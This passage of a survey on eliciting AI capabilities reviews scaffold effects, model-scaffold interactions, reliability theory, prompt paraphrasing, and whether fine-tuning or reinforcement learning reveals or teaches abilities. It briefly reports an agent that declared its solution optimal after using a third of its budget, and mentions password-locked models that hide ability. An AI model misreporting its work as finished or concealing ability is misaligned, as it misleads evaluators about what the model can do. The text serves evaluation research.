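- **Submission gate.** The scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had spent 95% of its labels. The agent spent them, but largely by scoring old prompts again in very large batches.
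- **Handoff.** When the agent submitted, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy, which received the saved prompt, a summary by its predecessor and all the earlier results.
- **Compaction.** The scaffold condensed the agent's working history every 40,000 tokens.

Handoff and compaction gave the best scores. The longer prompt and handoff together roughly doubled the score at every budget. The gate increased label use the most, but the extra labels improved the score only a little, so a tester can't fix early stopping just by forcing the agent to use its full budget.

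Shorter contexts also helped when early stopping wasn't the problem. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the agent already used most of them. The researchers divided the budget into five stages of 200 labels and started a fresh agent at each stage. Scores rose again, with about the same number of labels and roughly 2.4 times as many tokens. With a budget of 100 labels, stages of 10 worked better than stages of 20, and both beat a single run. A more elaborate scaffold with a manager and several sub-agents brought no improvement, and neither did a long instruction to try really hard.

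This result comes from one family of tasks, and the judge was the same model as the main agent, which may have made it unusually easy for Opus to learn what the judge scored highly. The note about learnability also contained information that a real user might not have. Nobody could truthfully tell an agent that a near-perfect solution exists for an open research problem. Still, like "Let's think step by step", the note revealed nothing about the answer itself, which in this case was what the judge scored highly.

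The setup clearly caused the plateau in these results. One agent in the work-harder loop wrote, after using 3,400 of its 10,000 labels, that its solution was optimal. A tester who accepted this claim would have recorded the agent's score as the model's limit, but other runs with the same weights did better after a fresh start. A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit if the runs kept trying new approaches until the budget ran out, and if restarts and shorter contexts failed to raise the score.

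## Comparing models across prompts and scaffolds

A tester can raise a token budget step by step, but prompts and scaffolds differ in kind, so there is no axis along which to plot them. The alternative is to run every model under every setup on the same tasks, which statisticians call a crossed design. The smallest version has two models and two setups. These scores are invented:

| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Average |
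|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 45 | 62.5 | 53.75 |

The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, which puts A ahead by 2.5 points. The main effect of the setup is the difference between the column averages, which puts Setup 2 ahead by 17.5 points. Moving to Setup 2 adds 30 points to A and 5 to B, whereas it would add 17.5 to each if there were no interaction. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 25 points.

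This interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking. B leads by 10 points under Setup 1 and A leads by 15 under Setup 2, so each model's overall score depends on how the tester combines the setups. Equal weights put A slightly ahead. Both models score 52 if Setup 1 gets 60% of the weight, and B leads if Setup 1 gets more. Taking each model's best result gives 70 for A and 55 for B, but B is still the better choice for a company committed to Setup 1.

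If the class C contains only these two setups, the interaction is also the difference between the two models' elicitation gaps under Setup 1. A tester who used Setup 1 missed 30 points of A's performance and 5 of B's, a difference of 25 points. So a gap measured on one model is a poor estimate of another model's gap unless the interaction is small.

Some interactions between model and setup appear on one scale but not another. If a better setup adds one unit of log-odds to every model's score, it lifts one model from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%. These gains differ by 16 percentage points but are equal in log-odds. A setup that adds the same log-odds to every model's score, or multiplies every score by the same factor, can't change the models' order. A genuine reversal therefore rules out both of these simple formulas for combining capability and elicitation.

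### Rankings that change with the scaffold

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five current models with four general scaffolds on three benchmarks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models scored as follows:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
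| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude's score relative to GPT's is 38 points higher in OpenHands than in PI. Each score comes from one run per task, so Claude's lead in OpenHands, which is only five tasks, could be luck. The 38-point interaction is less likely to be luck, because it is about three standard errors from zero even if we treat the four results as independent. However, it is also the largest of several interactions that a reader could pick from the table. There is fairly clear evidence that OpenHands suits Claude better than PI does, relative to GPT, but weaker evidence that Claude beats GPT in OpenHands.

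The transcripts suggest some mundane causes. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hung left the agent waiting with no error message to respond to. GPT set its own time limits on most of its commands. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept resending an incomplete edit command. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen, so the failure is poor evidence that Kimi lacks programming ability.

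Li and colleagues also ran Claude in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and GPT in OpenAI's Codex. Claude got its best score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT did not get its best score with Codex on any of them.

A larger grid gives a calmer picture. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged over 39 points. To find unusual pairings, the researchers calculated for each model m and scaffold h

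I_mh = score_mh − average_m − average_h + overall average

which is the amount by which a pairing beats or misses what the two averages would predict. In the invented table every such residual is 6.25 points, up or down. Qwen in the scaffold Goose scored 25.9, about 24 points below the prediction.

No scaffold was best for all ten models, but choosing a scaffold for each model helped little on average. Yao and colleagues made this choice on one set of tasks and tested it on another. It changed mean scores by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one scaffold for every model, and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Many of the apparent best pairings in a table like this probably reflect noise or differences too small to matter.

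Yao and colleagues found that stronger models varied less from scaffold to scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* pre-registered the same prediction but found otherwise. It compares five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling questions, with three attempts per question. On the harder questions, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model, scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The 28-point difference was the largest in the experiment, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all the models equally. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point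 difference can't be attributed to the scaffold's structure alone.

Public leaderboards offer many more pairings, though nobody designed them as an experiment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reconstructed the model and scaffold behind submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Six of the nine interactions they could test were significant, and in two pairs of scaffolds, the model determined which scaffold scored higher. An additive formula with no interactions fitted a connected group of 20 results almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), but this is weak evidence against interactions because the formula, with ten scaffolds and seven models, has 16 free parameters to fit 20 scores.

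Teams also choose their own models and put different amounts of work into them, so these comparisons can't isolate a scaffold's effect. Even repeat submissions under the same names differed by a median of 27 tasks, and in one case by 116.

Run-to-run noise is a problem for the designed experiments too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that studies which swap whole scaffolds usually run each combination only once or twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that a single run is not enough to distinguish an interaction on a particular task from random variation. Averaging over many tasks helps in estimating the overall interaction, but a tester has to repeat the run to learn whether a scaffold helps a model on one specific task.

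### Dividing up the variance

Ten models and seven scaffolds produce too many interactions to discuss one at a time. Researchers therefore treat the models, scaffolds and tasks as random draws from larger populations and estimate how much each source of variation contributes overall. The component σ²_M is the variance in the models' average performance, σ²_MA is the variance in the advantages that particular models have in particular scaffolds, and σ²_MI is the corresponding variance for particular tasks. The remaining variance, including run-to-run noise, is σ²_R.

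Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, combines such components into a measure of reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies it to AI agents. If every model attempts the same n_i tasks in the same n_a scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MI/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_R/(n_i · n_a))

This is the share of variation in the models' relative scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. It excludes the main effect of the scaffold, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

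Suppose that σ²_M is 1, σ²_MI is 2, σ²_MA is 0.5 and σ²_R is 3.3. Running 100 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce the contribution of σ²_MA. Running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds, the same number of runs, gives 0.81.

The researchers estimated the components from public results on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models (counting each effort setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. The reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. When they used the same data to rank complete systems, counting a good match between model and scaffold as part of what they were measuring, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading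 a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help far more, with a projected rise from 0.44 to 0.75.

These figures are imprecise because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, too few to estimate a spread reliably. The study also estimates how well one scaffold's ranking of the models predicts another's. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

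Several studies find that scaffolds matter much less than models, but the size of the difference depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in scientific tasks to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models as different as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their two scaffolds were both simple tool-using loops. Three similar models in three very different scaffolds would have produced a different split.

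A small main effect can also hide a large interaction between model and scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet one scaffold, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, had large effects on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options. The scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which averages to a one-point increase across the two models.

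There is still a good case that rankings mostly survive a change of scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark, and that a few scaffolds tuned for particular models will have little effect on an average over many scaffolds. This is plausible when one model is much stronger than the other, but buyers tend to compare models of similar strength, and a modest interaction between model and scaffold is enough to change their order.

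Generalizability theory assumes that setups are interchangeable samples of the same test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. A prompt that explained column addition would fail that requirement because it would make the task easier.

The theory also estimates a model's average over setups, as Jo and Wilson's method does over phrasings, so it counts σ²_MA as error. But part of that component is the extra improvement Model A gets from Setup 2, which is what a safety tester hopes to find.

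### METR's scaffold experiments

METR has tried several times to find out how much its own scaffolds were missing. In 2024 METR ran a series of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and question answering, with 500,000 tokens per task. By that budget the agents' success rates had levelled off. The main steps were:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
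| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same version with METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

The margins are 95% intervals that METR obtained by resampling the tasks. METR's best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step, the model proposed eight actions and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. Together, these additions raised the success rate by eight points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

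METR took this as tentative evidence that a competently trained agent is hard to improve much further. The margins of error are too wide for a firmer conclusion, because they are consistent with both a negligible further gain and a substantial one. The measured gain from the first step, post-training, is probably too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without it. Post-training also changes the weights, so it may have taught the model some new abilities as well as eliciting existing ones. Finally, METR favoured tasks that these agents could sometimes complete, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents.

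In February 2026 METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would produce better time horizon results than its own general scaffolds, as many people suspected. Its earlier checks with a few other models had shown no major improvement. METR mostly uses the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. The test compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data, known as bootstrap samples.

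Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Opus had 8 million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens and got nearly the same result, though the new result is preliminary.

Both products usually have a person checking the work, and at the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who did not exist. METR's result may not carry over to other tasks or scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the same Opus model scored almost ten points higher in Claude Code than in a standardised scaffold.

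Each of the four combinations in this test uses a different scaffold, so the test can't separate differences between the models from differences between the scaffolds. METR also has preliminary measurements of Opus in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct, which complete a two-by-two comparison. Opus seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If that holds up, the model and scaffold interact, because the same change of scaffold helps one model and hurts the other. One model could still be ahead in both scaffolds, but METR gives no figures.

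METR usually picks a scaffold for each model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it chooses the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set with six runs per task. This avoids rewarding a scaffold for a lucky result. In the invented table, this approach means comparing 70 with 55, the best score for each model. The comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into tuning for each model. In 2024, METR tuned its agents mainly for GPT-4 and reused the techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it acknowledged that this may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

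### Rewording the question

A prompt can vary much less than a scaffold and still change the answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several wordings of each question from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. An older OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The researchers switched off random sampling and compared four kinds of accuracy:

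- accuracy on the original wording
- average accuracy over all the wordings
- the share of questions that the model got right in at least one wording
- the share that it got right in every wording

Models' scores on the original wordings were usually within five percentage points of their averages over all the wordings, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one small Qwen model had an accuracy of 16.9% whether it was scored on the original wording or on its most frequent result over all the wordings. But the two results differed for 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses happened to cancel. In some cases, counting a question as correct if the model succeeded on any wording raised the model's score by about 30 percentage points.

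Faghih and colleagues call the "any wording" figure maximum capability and treat it as an approximate upper limit on the model's knowledge. This seems too generous, because a model with an independent 50% chance of answering correctly on each of five wordings would, by luck, get 97% of questions right in at least one wording and 3% in all five. Turning off random sampling doesn't remove the luck, because each new wording acts like another draw. The figure is therefore a form of pass@k, with wordings in place of attempts. A tester could measure the effect of the wording itself by comparing five wordings with five random samples from one wording.

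The researchers also tried to recover the missing answers by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models got more factual questions right. Much of the gain came from answering questions they would otherwise have declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

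Paraphrasing distorts comparisons between models less than the scaffold results might suggest. Each question has its own wording, so accidental advantages from wording tend to average out as the tester adds questions. A scaffold is the same for every question, so adding questions doesn't average out its effect on a model.

Averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the questions share. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. The models may have seen the original questions in training. Some paraphrases may also have been faulty, since human checkers judged that only 92% to 98% of the pairs they saw had exactly the same meaning. A stricter check of the paraphrases didn't change the study's conclusions.

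### Converting improvements into training compute

Seven points on a mathematics test and seven points on a factual quiz aren't equal improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It states how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

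1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would take a model to p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A prompt that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the same 7 points would be a compute-equivalent gain of only 10^0.35, or about 2.2.

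Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on some benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Including solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tasks and less on others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. The figures are now dated, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one, but the method is still useful.

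Compute-equivalent gain assumes that performance rises predictably with training compute within a family of models, and that each model makes the best use of its compute. It also assumes that extra training alone could match the enhancement's effect on performance. If no amount of training would let a model multiply twelve-digit numbers without tools, a calculator has no finite compute-equivalent gain on that task.

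The unit can also make a narrow improvement sound general, because more training tends to help with many tasks, while a calculator doesn't help with history questions. A tester also can't multiply the gains from two techniques to get their combined effect, since they may fix the same mistakes.

Step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, so its compute-equivalent gain depends on the size of the model the researchers tested. Setup 2 in the invented table adds 30 points to one model and 5 to the other, so no single number could express how much it helps.

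Finally, the calculation does not distinguish between drawing out an ability and adding one. Its largest figure, more than 3,900, is for instruction following by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. The same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

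## Whether fine-tuning draws out a capability or teaches it

Fine-tuning a model to raise its score changes the model's weights, just as further training changed InstructGPT's. Testers use fine-tuning because it works well. *The Elicitation Game* compares it with prompting and activation steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations) and recommends it as the method of choice for capability evaluations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovered most of the coding ability that researchers had locked behind a password. But fine-tuning can also teach a model the ability it was meant to reveal, and the scores may look the same in both cases.

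Suppose two models have to sort chemical reactions into groups A and B, and the prompt doesn't explain the letters. Both start at 50%, the score for guessing. One model can already identify reactions that give off heat and only has to learn that A means "gives off heat". The other has to learn the chemistry from the examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled reactions, both are right nearly every time. The same final score can therefore reflect an ability the model already had or one it learned during fine-tuning. If the ability were dangerous, a user could draw it out of the first model with a handful of examples, but would need a good dataset to teach it to the second.

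### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information a model takes in from its training examples. Their method uses prequential coding, in which a model encodes a list of labels one at a time and learns from each label before encoding the next.

Suppose Alice has the 1,000 reactions with their labels, and Bob has the reactions without them. They start with identical copies of the untrained model and agree on every detail of training. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction. If the model gives the correct label probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0.1 bits for 93%. Bob decodes the label, both of them train their copies on it, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the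 end, Bob has all the labels and can train exactly the same model as Alice without receiving any weights from her.

The number of bits that Alice sends is the sum of the model's losses on each label just before it trains on that label. Some of those bits would be necessary even with the fully trained model, because it is still slightly unsure about new reactions. Subtracting them gives the excess description length, or EDL:

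EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L_test)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Training may go through the data several times, but the sum covers only the first pass, because Alice needs to send each label only once.

In the chemistry example, suppose both models start with a loss of 1 bit per label and finish at 0.1.

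| | Loss on the first pass | Bits sent | Bits needed at the final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knew the chemistry | Falls to 0.1 within 10 examples | At most 109 | 100 | At most 9 |
| Model that had to learn it | Falls evenly over all 1,000 | About 550 | 100 | About 450 |

Nine bits can pick out one of 512 possibilities. That is plenty to specify what two letters mean but far too little to convey which reactions give off heat, so the first model's weights must already have contained most of the chemistry. Donoway and colleagues give the similar case of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show a model which kind of answer the tester wants.

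EDL can't be negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. The second condition can fail if the learning rate is too high, or if training continues until the model memorises the training examples and gets worse at new ones. If the average loss on the first pass were 0.2 bits per label and overtraining left the final model with a loss of 0.3 bits per label on new examples, the EDL for 1,000 labels would be −100 bits. Even when both conditions hold, noise in the test set can make a single measurement slightly negative.

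If the labels are random, there is nothing general to learn, so EDL should be about zero however long training lasts. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels in their experiments.

### What can make EDL misleading

Donoway and colleagues also track how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls from the start when training draws out an existing ability, because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs. If training teaches a new ability, EDL per example can rise before it falls. Suppose a task consists of 100 separate concepts, and the model learns each one from a single example. After 20 examples, most test questions still involve concepts the model hasn't seen, so little of what it has learned helps on the test. EDL per example peaks at about 180 examples, then falls as more examples repeat concepts the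 model has already learned.

Learning the answer format can disguise this pattern. In one of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models, a task has a format that is quick to learn and an underlying ability that is slow to learn. Say the format costs 2 bits per example at first and the cost falls evenly to zero over 10 examples, while the ability costs 1 bit and takes 1,000 examples. With one pass through the data, the definition gives these values:

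| Training examples | EDL from format | EDL from ability | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.05 |

A tester who tried only 10 and 100 examples would see a steep fall and might conclude that the model already had the ability, when it had barely begun to learn it. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

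EDL also depends on the training procedure. With a much lower learning rate, the model that knew the chemistry might need several passes through the data to reach the same final loss. Its losses on the first pass would stay high, and its EDL could approach the other model's 450 bits. A large EDL can therefore result from slow training, and comparisons between models or tasks are fair only if the training procedure is the same.

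A small EDL is harder to get by accident, but it doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A randomly chosen four-digit PIN takes about 13 bits to learn, and no model could know it in advance. The EDL has to be compared with the total amount there is to learn, which is about 13 bits for the PIN but far more for a programming language. Nobody can say exactly how many bits most real abilities contain, so there is no obvious place to draw the line between eliciting an ability and teaching it.

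General training also reduces the amount of data a model needs to learn new facts. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes two 7-billion-parameter models that were never trained to predict the name of a country's capital, although the names stayed in the text they read. The researchers then restored this training at different points. From the last checkpoint, the two models learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that an untrained model needed. The researchers also left all documents on astronomy, Rust (a programming language) or Chinese out of the training of 12 smaller models. When they put the documents back, 11 of the models regained half of the lost accuracy with 1.9% to 7.5% of the usual data on the subject.

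So a model can learn something from little training data without having been able to do it before. But the 7-billion-parameter models weren't starting from nothing. When the researchers shuffled the capitals among the countries, the last checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false pairs as the true ones, while an untrained model needed only 1.3 times as many. Presumably the models had already learned from other text to associate Paris with France. It seems more accurate to say that they had part of the ability than to call it latent or absent.

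### How little training is enough

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to train very few of the model's parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others measured how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this could close. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is one in 800,000. The pattern held across task formats, model families and model sizes, and extended to reasoning models.

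The experiments on EDL used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to the EDL theory, reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

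The best evidence that EDL tracks prior ability comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled that ability by first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Donoway and colleagues also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per parameter. If adapters have a similar capacity, one that falls behind at elicitation is far from full. Donoway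 and colleagues leave the reason for these thresholds open.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest updates. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random patterns of change to the model's weights and trains only the strength of each pattern. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the school maths benchmark GSM8K. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to store much mathematics. The training was still extensive, with three passes through 7,500 problems and four attempts at each, or about 90,000 marked answers.

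Some of the 15-point gain on GSM8K, from 76% to 91%, may have little to do with mathematics. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the model on harder problems with a different prompt template, and there they list the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%. Most of the gain could therefore come from how the model presents its answers. The other benchmarks in the second experiment are more informative. AMC23 and AIME24 are competition maths tests, and the average covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

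| Trained parameters | GSM8K | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 54.5% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 57.5% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87% of it. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so small differences in testing may affect these shares. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more parameters to get the same result on GSM8K, so the tiny updates may partly be drawing out Qwen's memory of such problems.

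The number of parameters needed depends on the training method, as EDL does. With 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked answers, reached only 83% on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model fit every detail of a worked answer, including wording that doesn't matter, while a reward provides at most one bit per attempt, about whether the attempt succeeded. A tester who used only supervised training could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

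*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found large gains in maths after training on very few problems, sometimes only one, and argues that one example adds almost no knowledge. The example itself probably does add little, but the model also learns from rewards on its many attempts at the problem. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The largest model may already have had more of the ability, or larger models may need fewer examples to learn something new, and the result is consistent with both.

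### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. EDL theory doesn't yet cover this kind of training, so researchers have mostly given models many attempts at each problem before and after training and compared the results.

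RLVR may not create new abilities, because it rewards only answers that the model produces itself, so a problem the model never solves gives it no successful answer to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of base models and their RLVR-trained versions on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

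Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME24, excluding one ambiguous case. Coding tasks, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests by luck, showed the same pattern.

Two further checks make the finding more convincing. The trained models gave less varied answers, which hurts when there are many attempts, but raising the temperature to restore the variety didn't close the gap. Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, and it clearly beat its base model across the whole curve. So the method can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Their claim that the trained models' reasoning already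 existed in the base models is less well supported, because they measured how likely the base model was to write that reasoning on only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, its original wrong answers came from always picking the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. Because the problems were well within the base model's reach, the result doesn't show whether training helps with harder ones that are beyond it.

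Part of the dispute is about how to define a capability. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, RLVR increased capability if the term means reliable success, but reduced it if the term means the best performance with 256 attempts and a perfect checker. The increase matters more to someone who can't check the answers.

Making a model more reliable can also enable it to complete new tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right half of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. It will complete a 10-step task about once in 1,000 attempts and a 40-step task about once in a trillion. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes 60% of the 10-step tasks and 13% of the 40-step ones. Measured by pass@k at any practical k, the 40-step task would look like a new ability, although the training only made the model more consistent at steps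 it could already do. Yue and colleagues' conclusion therefore may not carry over from short benchmark problems to long tasks.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that a short period of training mostly fixes the format of answers, while sustained training adds a modest gain in reasoning. Switching off internal features that the model uses for arithmetic lowered its maths accuracy substantially, but adding those features directly to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. RLVR therefore did more than strengthen these existing features, though other existing features might account for the rest of the gain.

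*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests this more directly. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves in 256 attempts. But the teacher may have supplied the new reasoning, as in Yue and colleagues' distilled model, so the result is weaker evidence about learning from rewards alone.

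A rise in pass@256 also doesn't prove that the ability is new, because training may only have made a rare success more common. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. Testing the base model with more attempts would help show whether it could already solve the problem on rare occasions.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that short RLVR runs mainly improve format and reliability, and some evidence that longer or guided training goes further. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more RLVR would eventually make a model outperform its base version at large k.

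## Tests on models whose hidden capability is known

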